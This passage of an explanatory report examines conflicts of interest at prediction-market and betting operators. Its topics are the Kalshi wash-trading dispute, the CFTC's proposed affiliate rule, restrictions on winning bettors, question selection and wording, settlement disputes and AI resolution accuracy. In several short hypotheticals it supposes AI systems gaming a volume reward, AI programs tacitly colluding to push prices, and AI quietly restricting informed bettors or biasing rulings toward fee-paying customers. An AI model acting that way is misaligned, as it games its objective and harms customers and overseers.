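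Kalshi (2026) denied the accusation on September 22. It said that its system blocks traders from trading with themselves, that it bans prearranged trades between partners and looks for them, and that it pays market makers a flat fee for keeping orders available, not for volume. It said the trades in question were between one market maker that was "pretty consistently wrong" and hundreds of distinct traders who were faster. Kalshi argued that wash trading would leave neither side with a profit.

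If those hundreds of traders were independent of the market maker, this is good evidence against wash trading. It is weaker evidence that the volume reflected customer demand, because an exchange can use incentives to buy a good deal of volume without anyone making a fake trade. A market maker that receives a flat fee can afford to lose on its trades, and fast traders will keep taking its money for as long as it does. In Kalshi's own example of its programs, a firm earns $100,000 a month for keeping $5,000 orders on both sides of the market. Since July, Kalshi has also refunded trading fees on these contracts to firms that clear their own trades.

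Regulators are examining more than $5 billion of the recurring ether trades, according to BigGo Finance's *Kalshi to End Volume Rewards as CFTC Reviews $5 Billion in Ether* (2026). Kalshi has filed to end a separate Volume Incentive Program no earlier than October 13, without giving a reason. The accusation concerns ether futures, not forecasts, and doesn't depend on the market maker being an affiliate. It matters for forecasting mainly because volume is the figure that exchanges advertise and investors watch.

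Volume is even easier to inflate in an LMSR, where a trader who buys 44.2 shares and immediately sells them back pays only fees. If the trader is an affiliate of the operator, those fees stay within the group. A thousand such round trips during a quiet night would add about 88,000 shares to the day's volume and leave the price unchanged. If an AI operator's training rewarded volume and it could trade on its own market, it would have an obvious way to raise its score without attracting any customers.

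### The CFTC's proposed rule

On July 30, 2026, the CFTC proposed to ban firms from trading for their own account on an exchange with which they share control. The ban has one exception, for an affiliate that acts as a genuine market maker. To qualify, the affiliate and its exchange would have to meet these conditions:

- The exchange fills the affiliate's orders last at every price, even if the affiliate posted them first.
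- The affiliate continuously offers both to buy and to sell, for a minimum number of hours and with a limited gap between its prices.
- It takes no directional positions, meaning bets on one outcome, except in connection with those quotes.
- An independent company monitors the affiliate's finances and the exchange's handling of conflicts, and certifies every year that both comply.
- Customers receive a plain notice about the affiliate in each trading session, before their first order.

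The exchange would also have to offer outside firms incentives at least as good as its affiliate's.

The CFTC took comments on the proposal until October 5. The law firm Davis Polk counts 77 numbered questions in it and reads them as a sign that the final rule could look quite different. There was no sign of a final version by the end of November, when the CFTC completed a different rule for event contracts. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that this other rule changes how exchanges report trades and makes them collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. The identity data should make affiliate trading easier to spot, but the rule doesn't restrict such trading. For now, exchanges may have trading affiliates if they follow the CFTC's general rules on conflicts of interest and fair access.

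The condition that an exchange fill its affiliate's orders last stops it from moving the affiliate to the front of the queue. The CFTC expects this to shrink the affiliate's role automatically, because outside market makers who match the affiliate's prices will get the trades. O'Boyle notes that one unnamed exchange already fills its affiliate's orders last.

But the condition applies only among orders at the same price. If outsiders bid 60 cents and the affiliate bids 61, the affiliate still trades first. It can often afford the higher bid because its fees go to its own group. If everyone pays a fee of 1 cent a contract, an outside firm that buys one contract and sells another needs a 2-cent gap between the two prices to break even, while the affiliate's owner needs no gap. The affiliate therefore has an advantage even when the formal incentives are equal. Customers would benefit from its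 tighter prices, but the exchange could remain dependent on it.

The condition that an affiliate's orders be filled last has no effect where the affiliate is the only market maker, which is also where it can move the price most cheaply. The CFTC asks whether the other conditions are enough in that case. It also asks how the rule would work on systems without an order book, citing Kalshi's parlays, for which traders request a quote. An LMSR has no queue either, so the condition would have no effect there.

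Requiring the affiliate to quote both buying and selling prices does more than any other condition to restore the cost of pushing the price, because the affiliate can't post a high price and refuse to buy at it. If it raises its quotes from 59 and 61 cents to 69 and 71, anyone who believes the probability is 60% can sell to it at 69 and expect to earn 9 cents a contract.

The strength of the condition depends on numbers that the proposal lets each exchange set, subject to the agency's review. If the maximum gap is 10 cents, an affiliate that believes the probability is 60% can quote 60 and 70. The midpoint is then 5 cents too high, and no informed trader can profit by correcting it. Othman and Sandholm's profit-seeking dealer, which quotes 52 and 62, would also satisfy such a rule. In general, the midpoint can be wrong by half the permitted gap. The required terms don't include a minimum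 order size, though the CFTC asks whether to set one. Without a minimum, an affiliate could offer to trade one contract at a time, and a trader who corrected the price could gain only 9 cents.

A ban on directional positions would stop the affiliate in the LMSR example, which moves the price by buying 44.2 Yes shares. It would also stop an affiliate from betting on what it had learned from other people's orders. The ban is much harder to apply to quotes. An affiliate that quotes 69 and 71 when everyone else believes 60% will soon own many Yes contracts, all acquired by quoting both sides. An honest market maker that reacted slowly to bad news would hold the same position. The losing market maker in Kalshi's account of the ether trades shows that a firm can be wrong repeatedly while meeting its obligations.

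The agency considered limiting the position an affiliate could hold at the end of a trading period, but decided against it because genuine market makers sometimes hold large positions and the right limit would vary by product. Both reasons are sound, but O'Boyle finds it unclear how the agency would enforce the condition without a limit. A regulator could instead check whether an affiliate's quotes were off in the same direction across hundreds of similar contracts, and whether those errors tended to increase the fees its exchange collected.

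A strict ban would block useful trades along with harmful ones. On an order book, an affiliate that knows a price is too low can profit by buying from outsiders, and its purchases improve the forecast.

An outside monitor is better placed than the exchange to notice the exchange's affiliate pushing a price, but yearly certification is slow for contracts that last a few hours. If the monitor finds a breach, which it can do at any time, the CFTC intends the affiliate to lose its exemption immediately. The exchange chooses the monitor, and the CFTC asks how to define the monitor's independence.

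The notice to customers could help in the way Hanson and Oprea's model suggests, because traders can allow for a bias they expect. They would learn from it that an affiliate exists, but not which price would benefit the affiliate. The notice also goes only to people who are about to trade, so it doesn't reach those who just see the price on the news.

The proposed rule defines an affiliate by control, while the derivation depends on who shares the profits and losses. K&L Gates' *Vertical Integration Under Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the rule's definition of control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. Susquehanna's 45% stake in Rothera may or may not give it that power. An owner with a 45% share would recover 45 cents of each dollar that its trading arm lost to the exchange's market maker, so pushing the price would cost it 55% as much as it would cost an outsider.

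The CFTC also considered requiring that none of the affiliate's money come from the exchange, but decided against it because a parent company often funds both. Separate funding would limit how long an affiliate could keep pushing the price, but doing so would still cost the owner nothing if the owner also collected the market maker's gains.

**Separate staff and systems.** The proposal would also require exchanges to keep their staff, offices and private data apart from those of an affiliate. These rules are designed for conflicts that spread when people or files move between two organizations. If AI programs ran both, separating their data would still prevent the affiliate from seeing private orders. But two programs trained to maximize the owner's combined profit would have the same incentive to push a price, and could act on it without communicating.

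## Choosing the traders and the questions

An operator can shape the forecast by deciding who may trade, how much, and on what, even if it leaves its formula and fees alone and stays out of its own market. Take the LMSR market with b = 100 that opens at 50 cents. A trader who correctly believes that Yes has an 80% chance would raise the price to 80 cents, at an average cost to the operator of $19.27. If the operator caps her account at 10 shares, she still pays according to the published cost function, but she can raise the price only to 52.5 cents, and the operator's average cost falls to $2.88.

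### What a customer is worth

When the operator takes the other side of every trade, a customer's average profit after fees is the operator's average loss. Informed traders generally trade only when they expect to profit after fees, so an operator that considers each trade separately would rather not serve them, however high its fee. The operator collects both fees and trading losses from uninformed traders.

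Suppose a bookmaker thinks two teams are evenly matched and charges 52 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given team wins. Few people have heard about an injury that gives team A a 60% chance. A bettor who has heard gains 8 cents on average from each ticket on A. The other customers split evenly between the teams, so the bookmaker loses 8 cents on half their tickets and gains 12 on the rest, an average profit of 2 cents. If informed bettors buy a share α of all tickets, its average profit per ticket, in cents, is

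2(1 − α) − 8α.

This turns negative once α exceeds 20%. A bookmaker that couldn't tell its customers apart would have to charge everyone more or correct its odds, but one that recognizes the informed bettors can refuse them and keep earning 2 cents on each ticket it sells to the others. It can also keep the mistaken odds, which cost it nothing as long as the remaining customers split evenly.

If 60% of the remaining customers backed team A, the mistake would wipe out the bookmaker's profit, and the bookmaker would want to know what the informed bettor knows. It could find out cheaply by limiting her to one ticket instead of 100. It would then lose 8 cents instead of $8, and could move its odds after seeing which team she picked. That would improve the forecast for this match, but she would have little reason to look for the next injury.

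An exchange that earns its money from fees collects them from winners and losers alike, so it profits from an informed trader's own trades. She hurts the exchange only by winning money that other customers would have used for more trades. Suppose a customer deposits $100, trades until it is gone and pays a fee of 1 cent per contract. If he also loses 1 cent per contract to other traders, he trades 5,000 contracts and pays $50 in fees. If better-informed traders take 4 cents per contract from him, he trades 2,000 contracts and pays $20.

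This motive is weaker than the bookmaker's, and the exchange can act on it by charging winners instead of refusing them. Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues note in *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets* that Betfair could withhold up to 60% of a winning bettor's profits. A trader who could earn $19.27 on average from $10 of research would keep only $7.71 after a 60% charge, so she wouldn't do the research. An exchange whose affiliate makes markets also has the bookmaker's motive, in proportion to the affiliate's share of the trading.

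### Restrictions on winning customers

In early 2025 the UK Gambling Commission asked large online betting companies for data on their customers' accounts during 2024. According to the law firm Wiggin's *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, the companies had restricted 643,779 of almost 15 million active accounts, or 4.31%, for purely commercial reasons. They had reduced the permitted stake on 62% of the restricted accounts and closed 52%, often doing one and then the other. SBC News' *UKGC seeks fair spotlight on commercial restrictions* (2025) reports that 22% of the accounts with reduced stakes could bet less than 1% of the normal maximum, and another 36% could bet between 1% and 9% of it.

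About 47% of the restricted accounts were in lifetime profit, compared with 25% of all accounts. These figures imply that the companies restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and 3% of the others. The restrictions may themselves cause part of that difference, since customers whose accounts close while they are ahead can't later lose their winnings. Past profit is also a poor sign of skill, because many customers are ahead by luck.

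Bookmakers have a better sign, closing line value, which compares the odds a customer took with the odds just before the event. Someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket that later costs 55 has beaten the closing line, whether or not the ticket wins. A staff memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) compared this measure with customers' betting limits at the state's licensed operators. Customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have their limits reduced, and those who didn't were more likely to have them raised. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to have VIP status.

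This is stronger evidence than the British profit figures. A customer who beats the closing line has bet in the direction the odds later moved, so operators were restricting the people whose bets could have improved the early odds.

The Massachusetts operators had limited only 0.64% of accounts as of December 2024. The British figure covers closures as well as limits and counts only active accounts, which may explain some of the gap. Both percentages are small, but informed bettors are also few, and neither regulator reports what share of them the operators restricted. In a survey of almost 10,000 British bettors, 31.9% said that a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past year, up from 25.6% in 2023 (Racing Post, *Betting account restrictions on the rise*). People who answer a racing newspaper's survey are probably keener bettors than most.

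Since June 1, 2026, Massachusetts has required operators that limit a customer's betting to tell the customer why within 48 hours. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* quotes a DraftKings notice about activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency", meaning that the customer bet when the odds looked wrong. Fanatics told customers that it suspected arbitrage, which means combining bets at different bookmakers to guarantee a profit. Other notices mentioned coordinated betting. Edelstein (2026), in *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, found the same repeated words in two DraftKings letters and concluded that they came from a template.

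Some of the reasons bookmakers give for refusing customers have little to do with forecasting. One customer received a letter accusing him of exploiting delays in live odds. A bettor who sees a goal seconds before the bookmaker updates its prices adds almost nothing to the forecast, because the bookmaker is about to make the same correction. Refusing customers who notice wrong odds hours or days in advance harms the forecast more.

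Wiggin explains that British law gives nobody a right to bet, and that a betting operator may refuse anyone as long as it does not discriminate on a protected characteristic such as race. Being a successful gambler is not a protected characteristic. France and Spain, by contrast, do not let bookmakers limit individual customers' stakes, according to SBC News.

### Bookmakers that welcome winners

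Some bookmakers choose to accept informed bettors. Grant and colleagues divide bookmakers in European football betting into position-takers, such as Ladbrokes and William Hill, and book-balancers, such as Pinnacle and SBOBet. Position-takers seldom change their odds, accept the risk of unequal betting and restrict customers who look informed. Book-balancers move their odds to even out the betting, charge lower margins and place few restrictions on customers.

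Grant and colleagues compared the odds of one bookmaker of each type at nine times during the last day before 2,132 matches. SBOBet's odds had changed since the previous check 77% of the time, compared with 12.4% for Ladbrokes. Pinnacle explains its policy by saying that it earns its money on volume, whoever wins, and that it needs "sharp players to help tighten our odds".

The differences between the two groups' odds were sometimes large enough to guarantee a profit. Grant and colleagues found 545 such opportunities, about half of which required a bet on the favourite at a position-taker. They conclude that position-takers' restrictions generally stop anyone from using them. They also discuss an earlier suggestion by Franck and others that a bookmaker may post overly generous odds to attract customers, because it can turn away the people who bet mainly on those odds. If so, the restrictions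 protect bookmakers from their pricing mistakes and also let them afford to misprice odds deliberately.

A case the *Guardian* reported in 2016 shows how quickly a position-taker can react. A woman deposited £30,000 with Bet365, lost £23,000 on horse races in a day, and received an email raising her maximum bet. The next day she won £47,000, and the company cut her maximum on racing to £1. Two days of results are weak evidence of skill, though the company may have learned more from her choice of bets.

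Excluding bettors from one bookmaker matters less when they can bet at another. Retail bookmakers can watch Pinnacle's odds or buy its estimates, so they still get some of the excluded bettors' information. An operator that runs the only market on a question has no rival to copy, so if it turns informed traders away, their information may never affect any price.

Bookmakers chose their customers long before they had software to help. *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (Strumpf, 2003) studies the records of six illegal operations in and around New York in the 1990s. The bookmaker approved or refused each new bettor, and the larger operations paid recruiters in a way that rewarded signing up customers who would bring in revenue. The larger operations also charged loyal fans more, with New York Yankees fans paying an extra 4.2 cents per dollar bet.

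Regulators are now asking how much of this work AI does. In April 2025 the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked operators whether they used AI to change customers' limits, and promised to keep the answers confidential. *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* (Tupikova, 2026) says that in September 2026 the commission told its staff to question DraftKings about a *New York Times* investigation and to survey licensed operators' use of AI. *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction* (Pearson, 2026) reports that New York has proposed rules that would bar betting companies from using AI to customize bonuses or wagers. Closing line value gives a program quick feedback on every customer, so a program that set limits to raise betting profit could learn to restrict informed bettors without being told to.

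### Makers and takers on Kalshi

Kalshi's rules exclude informed traders who have access to nonpublic information about a contract's subject. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity brothers who traded on the news helped drive the price of Yes from about 70 cents to 30. Bezos did not attend. Kalshi's rule would in principle have forbidden those trades. Blocking them would have been fairer to the people buying Yes but would have made the price less accurate.

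Two studies measure who wins and loses among the traders Kalshi does admit. Both distinguish makers, who post offers, from takers, who accept them. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) covers 313,972 contract prices from 2021 to April 2025, counting the Yes and No sides of each trade separately. Prices were fairly good forecasts and improved as the close approached, but they showed a favourite-longshot bias. From a line fitted to the data, the study estimates that a Yes contract wins about 96.5% of the time at 95 cents and 3.4% at 5 cents. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average.

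After fees, takers' average return was −31.46% and makers' was −11.99%. Both averages can be negative because each purchase counts equally, regardless of price. When a 5-cent contract fails, its buyer loses 100% and the person on the other side gains only about 5%. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 1.9% after fees. Bürgi and colleagues apply the same fee to both sides. Bartlett and O'Hara report that makers paid no fees before April 2025, so makers' actual returns were probably slightly higher.

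Bartlett and O'Hara avoid the problem with percentages by counting cents per contract. They studied 41.6 million trades up to March 2026 in two kinds of market. Single-name markets concern one person or company, and a few insiders may know the answer. Broad-based markets concern things like stock indexes, inflation and the price of bitcoin.

| | Single-name | Broad-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trades | 3.0 million | 38.6 million |
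| Makers' average profit per contract, before fees | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |
| Share of contracts that makers won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Average price of Yes, minus how often Yes occurred | 4.5 points | 0.2 points |

Takers lost whatever makers gained. The profit figures assume that makers held every position until settlement, which most makers on Polymarket do.

Informed trading was heavier in the single-name markets. The same amount of net buying moved prices further there, and the movement lasted, as it should if the buyers were informed. Makers still earned more than twice as much per contract there, because takers in these markets pay too much for Yes. Single-name contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time.

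### Choosing questions for activity

An operator that admits everyone can still influence which questions informed traders work on. Kalshi's standard fee is 7% of p(1 − p) per contract, where p is the price in dollars. The fee is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents and a third of a cent at 5 cents, so a close contest earns the exchange about five times as much per contract as a question whose answer is nearly certain. Kalshi can also collect fees more often on the same money when markets settle quickly, because it holds traders' money until a contract settles or they close the position. A trader can use $100 from a market that settles tonight to trade again tomorrow, but money in a market on next year's unemployment rate may be tied up for months.

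Traders' activity largely fits these incentives. The most common market lifetime in Bürgi and colleagues' data is 24 hours, even though they excluded markets that reset every hour. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, Kalshi had listed over 7 million markets by March 2026, and 87% were software-generated parlays. Broad-based markets accounted for about 15% of Kalshi's 258.7 million trades, and most of those markets were daily or hourly bets on stock indexes and cryptocurrencies. The busiest tenth of the 46,282 contracts in Bürgi and colleagues' data attracted about 85% of the money, and the median contract drew $8,982.

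An exchange can list millions of markets without dropping useful questions to make room for parlays, but traders' attention is more limited. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose uninformed traders lose 3 cents a contract to anyone who has researched the question, and researching a flu outbreak costs $600. If the operator put the flu question at the top of the app, uninformed traders would trade 30,000 contracts, so a specialist could earn $900 and would do the research. A football match in the same position would draw 300,000 contracts. If the operator featured the match instead and trading on flu fell to 3,000 contracts, the specialist could earn only $90, so she wouldn't do the research and the flu price would remain a guess. At 1.75 cents a contract, the operator would collect $5,250 in fees from the top position by featuring the match, compared with $525 by featuring the flu question.

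An operator can also use advertising to select for uninformed customers. Grant and colleagues cite Newall's finding that British bookmakers tended to advertise exotic bets, such as which player will score first, and they see this as a way to attract such customers.

The wording of a question also matters. In January 2026 Kalshi ran a market on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. A few minutes into the call, Netflix's co-chief executive talked about acquiring "Warner Brothers", and the price of Yes jumped. But the rules required the exact phrase, and traders who had noticed this bought No until Yes had fallen from about 90 cents to below 40. Their close reading of the rules made the price a better forecast of whether someone would say that exact phrase, which is of little use to anyone who wants to know about the acquisition.

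Takers' preference for Yes gives the operator a further choice about how to word questions and which ones to list. In single-name markets, takers bought Yes in 60% of trades, but only 31% of the markets settled Yes. Asking whether Bezos will stay away would push the error in the opposite direction if takers are drawn to the word "Yes", but would change little if they are drawn to the more exciting outcome. Neither Kalshi study distinguishes between these explanations. In either case, an exchange whose affiliate makes markets would profit from the bias, so it has a reason to list more questions that produce it.

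It is clearer why an operator would neglect some questions than how much the neglect worsens the forecasts. In the data of Bürgi and colleagues, the bias was largest in the fifth of contracts with the least trading, but it was only about two-fifths larger than in the busiest fifth. That comparison leaves out contracts with under $1,000 of trading and questions that nobody listed. It also measures calibration, and a market without informed traders can be well calibrated but give readers very little information.

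### The subsidy from uninformed traders

An operator could reply that popular questions help fund good forecasts. Informed traders make their money from less informed ones, and in the model Hanson and Oprea used, extra uninformed orders made research more profitable. On this view, an exchange that fills its markets with fans increases the reward for being better informed than they are.

Kalshi's single-name markets offer some support. Bartlett and O'Hara write the condition for a maker to stay in business as

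s + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ,

where α is the share of takers who are informed, ℓ is the maker's average loss to them per contract, σ is her average gain from the others, and s is what she earns from the gap between her buying and selling prices. At a price of 50 cents, a taker who already knows the answer costs her 50 cents a contract. The typical s of about 3 cents would cover those losses only if no more than 6% of takers were informed. Anything beyond that has to come from σ, the uninformed takers' mistakes.

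In these markets, takers who were wrong lost $24.9 million to makers, and makers paid $20.3 million to takers who were right. So about 82% of the losing takers' money went to winning takers. That overstates the reward for information, because some of the winners were only lucky. In the Bezos market, makers still came out $29,274 ahead after paying the fraternity brothers, so they had no reason to withdraw their offers.

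However, the same buying pushes prices up. Yes was most overpriced in the markets with the most informed trading, so the informed traders corrected only part of the error that attracted them. They have good reason to stop short, because selling Yes is risky. Someone who sold Yes to every willing taker in every single-name market would have made $9.9 million before fees, over twice what makers earned from trading on both sides, but with more than three times the variation from market to market. The worst fifth of markets for this seller all settled Yes.

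Growth hasn't removed the bias either. Bartlett and O'Hara found that single-name takers' tendency to pick the losing side was near zero through most of 2024 and had risen sharply by early 2026, while trading boomed. Bürgi and colleagues found some sign that the favourite-longshot bias was weaker in early 2025, but they found the bias at every level of trading volume. They add that fees discourage some of the best-calibrated people from taking part. Someone who believes the market's prices are about right expects to lose the fee by trading.

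The subsidy also supports research only on the questions that uninformed traders bet on. Money that fans lose on football rewards research into football, and it reaches a flu specialist only if some of those fans bet on flu too. And the subsidy depends on whom the operator admits. If a bookmaker limits informed bettors to stakes of a few pence, uninformed customers lose just as much, but the bookmaker keeps their losses instead of the money rewarding research.

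## Deciding how questions are settled

An operator that never adjusted its prices, fees or customer list would still decide how questions are settled, and therefore who gets paid. Traders who expect the ruling to differ from what actually happens will forecast the ruling, like the forecaster who expected the operator to record some rainy days as dry.

Suppose Yes trades at 70 cents in a market on whether a singer will perform at a halftime show. She might sing, appear briefly without a microphone, or stay away. The price equals the chance that she sings plus the chance that she appears briefly and the operator counts that as performing, so very different beliefs can produce the same price.

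| Chance that she sings | Chance of a brief appearance | Chance that the operator counts a brief appearance | Price of Yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 20% | 0% | 70 cents |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 70 cents |
| 30% | 40% | 100% | 70 cents |

### One halftime show, two rulings

Something very like this happened in February 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, Kalshi's market on who would perform at the Super Bowl drew more than $47.3 million in trading, and a similar one on Polymarket drew over $10 million. Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics in the background of Bad Bunny's show, without a microphone. Polymarket's contract settled as Yes. Under Kalshi's rules, dancing without singing did not count, but it was unclear whether she had sung. Kalshi used a clause that gives it sole discretion in such cases, froze trading and paid both sides the last traded price,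 26 cents for Yes and 74 for No. A trader who had backed Yes complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700.

Everyone could watch the show before Kalshi ruled, so the 26-cent price mostly reflected how traders expected Kalshi to rule, and Kalshi then settled the market at that price. This policy would be dangerous if traders expected it, because they could profit by moving the price. In an LMSR market with b = 100, a trader who raises the price from 50 to 60 cents buys 40.5 shares for $22.31. If the operator settles at the last price, she receives $24.33, whatever happened at the show.

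Rulings also affect how accurate a market appears. With Yes at 26 cents, the squared error is 0.07 if the operator rules No and 0.55 if it rules Yes. An operator that wanted a good record could settle doubtful questions for whichever side its market already favoured.

Polymarket leaves disputed questions to UMA, a separate blockchain protocol. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the process. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit, and the answer stands unless someone else challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. People challenge about 1.5% of proposals. Holders of UMA's token then vote, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

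Disputes sometimes continue after the vote. A 2025 market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July drew over $200 million in trading. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the voters ruled No. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that traders objected to the concentration of voting power, while a UMA co-founder denied manipulation. According to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026), two investors sued Polymarket in July 2026 over a market on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin. The market settled as No, although the investors say an official filing showed a sale of 32 bitcoin.

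### Traders who decide the outcome

Outcome manipulation means changing the result to profit from a position in the market. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, models a market whose traders also decide its outcome, as when employees bet on the launch date of their own product. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1. Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and then each votes 0 or 1. A share pays the average of the two votes in dollars. Anyone who has traded votes to maximize their profit, but Bob votes honestly if he hasn't traded.

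Suppose the market is an LMSR with b = 100, it opens at 50 cents, and Bob is certain to trade. Alice raises the price to 80 cents, after which she does best by voting 1. Bob can also vote 1 and raise the price to a dollar, earning $22.31. Or he can vote 0, which makes each share worth 50 cents, and lower the price to 50 cents. That also earns him $22.31, so 80 cents is the highest price at which he will vote 1. If he does, Alice earns $47.00, and together they take the market maker's maximum loss of $69.31.

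The final price predicts the outcome perfectly in this case, but Bob ignores his signal when he votes, and Alice's vote may not match hers. Checking only the market's accuracy would not reveal this problem.

Prices reveal Alice's expectation only if Bob is unlikely enough to trade, because she must then predict his honest vote. An observer can usually work out her signal from the price she sets. Bob's chance of trading has to be below about 17% in one of the paper's LMSR examples, where each signal is right 60% of the time, and below about 4% in another, where signals are right 90% of the time. These figures come from a game in which each person controls half the result, and Chakraborty and Das expect weaker incentives where individuals have little influence.

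They also assume that both votes are equally burdensome. In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) instead study two employees who gain or lose something by working hard, apart from any effect on their trading. If that gain or loss lies within a suitable range, both employees trade honestly and work as they would have without the market. If it is zero, they may do neither.

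### Moving the price that settles a contract

Traders can also manipulate a contract that settles on the price of something they can buy. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader who holds Yes can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price above the starting price.

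After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. Part of the price movement reversed within another ten seconds, which suggests that the orders did not reflect news. The jump was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to even and a small price move could decide the outcome.

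Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late order flow as manipulated. When that flow went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, the side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Some of the gap would appear even if the late orders were honest, since heavy selling tends to accompany falling prices. The reversals are better evidence. In the manipulated windows, 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million, while retail traders lost $7.6 million. The study identified these accounts by their profits, which don't prove intent, but they only broke even in the other windows.

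In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator pushes only the contract's price and loses money to informed traders. Here the manipulator changes the result, so an informed trader can be right about where Bitcoin was heading and still lose.

The settlement rule largely determined whether this was profitable. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same rule, but late order flow rose by only about 7% and the price did not reverse. Two weeks after Bloomberg reported the study in July, Polymarket announced that it would settle on an average price. From August 14 it averaged the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push had a sixth of its former effect. In the 79 days before the switch, a group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in the manipulated windows, but they made only $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards.

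### When the operator makes the ruling

An operator that settles its own questions can choose the outcome directly, whereas the Bitcoin traders had to spend money on Bitcoin and might still have failed to move the price far enough, and Alice had to guess whether Bob would trade. Recording No takes the operator no more effort than recording Yes, which resembles the zero-cost case where Di and colleagues' honesty result can fail. The operator also knows every customer's position, so it can calculate what each ruling is worth before it decides.

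How much an operator gains from a ruling depends on whether it takes the other side of trades. In the earlier LMSR market with Yes at 80 cents, recording No leaves the operator $138.63 better off than recording Yes. An exchange pays out a dollar for each matched pair of contracts whichever outcome it records, so it has no direct stake unless an affiliate holds a position.

The exchange may still have a financial interest in which customers win. In the earlier fee example, a customer who trades until his $100 is gone pays the exchange $20 to $50. A professional who withdraws $100 of winnings pays no more fees on that money. A program that chose rulings to maximize later fees could learn to favour the first customer. Steptoe's account does not suggest that Kalshi had such a motive in the Cardi B case.

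Ambiguous questions give the operator the most discretion. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which tests AI forecasters on Kalshi, excludes one such market, which asks which AI model is best. Well-known rankings can disagree, so the operator's choice of ranking decides who wins. An operator could choose after looking at customers' positions and easily defend either ruling. The paper predicts that such contracts will disappear as exchanges standardize their rules.

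Expecting a biased ruling can also discourage traders from correcting a biased price. In the earlier example, the affiliate pushes Yes from 60 to 70 cents when the true chance is 60%. An informed trader who expects an honest ruling sells until the price is back at 60 cents. If she expects the operator to record a quarter of No outcomes as Yes, a Yes share is worth 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 70 cents, so she leaves the price alone.

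### Settlement by AI

AI could settle questions cheaply and treat every customer alike, but its mistakes matter even if they favour nobody. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event with a 1% chance is ruled to have happened. If the AI gets 10% of questions wrong at random, the contract is worth 10.8 cents instead of 1 cent, because most Yes rulings would be mistakes. With a 2% error rate, it is worth about 3 cents.

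Measured accuracy varies widely by type of question. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o answered 89.3% of Polymarket questions correctly, compared with 98.2% for the answers people propose to UMA. In a test by Chainlink Labs, AI answered 99.7% of sports questions correctly. Models did worse on questions about the order of events or how often a speaker would say a phrase.

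Kota tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions and gave them all the same search results. The best model got 82.4% right, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence got 83.4%. Voting helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Letting them debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, because confident but wrong models persuaded the others. When all three agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota proposes sending the other questions to people.

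The three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026, so current error rates are probably lower. The test also counts Kalshi's own rulings as the right answers, which better models wouldn't fix. A program that copied all of Kalshi's rulings, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Wen and colleagues use UMA's rulings in the same way. Their best model agreed with UMA on 89.6% of 259 disputed Polymarket markets, which shows that AI can predict what the voters will decide, but not that the voters were right.

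When an AI settles a question, the operator still makes decisions such as which model to use, what instructions to give it and which sources it may read. If the operator can change these after trading starts, it can influence the ruling.

### Scoring people against each other

Some questions never get an answer that the operator can use. Nobody observes what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected, and the outcome of a forecast for 2100 will come too late to pay the forecaster. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways to pay people for answers to such questions by comparing their answers with other people's.

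The simplest method, output agreement, pays two people if their answers match. In Lehmann's example, they label a picture of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognizes the species does better by writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species. The payment discourages people from reporting what only they know.

Proxy scoring pays people more the closer their reports are to a combination of other people's reports, such as the average. In reciprocal scoring, the target is the median report of a separate reference group. This method can reward honest effort if everyone thinks the group's median is a better estimate than their own. Karger and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 by randomly dividing 1,284 online participants into three groups. They told one group that it would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of people with excellent records. That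 group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of the group that received no reward for accuracy.

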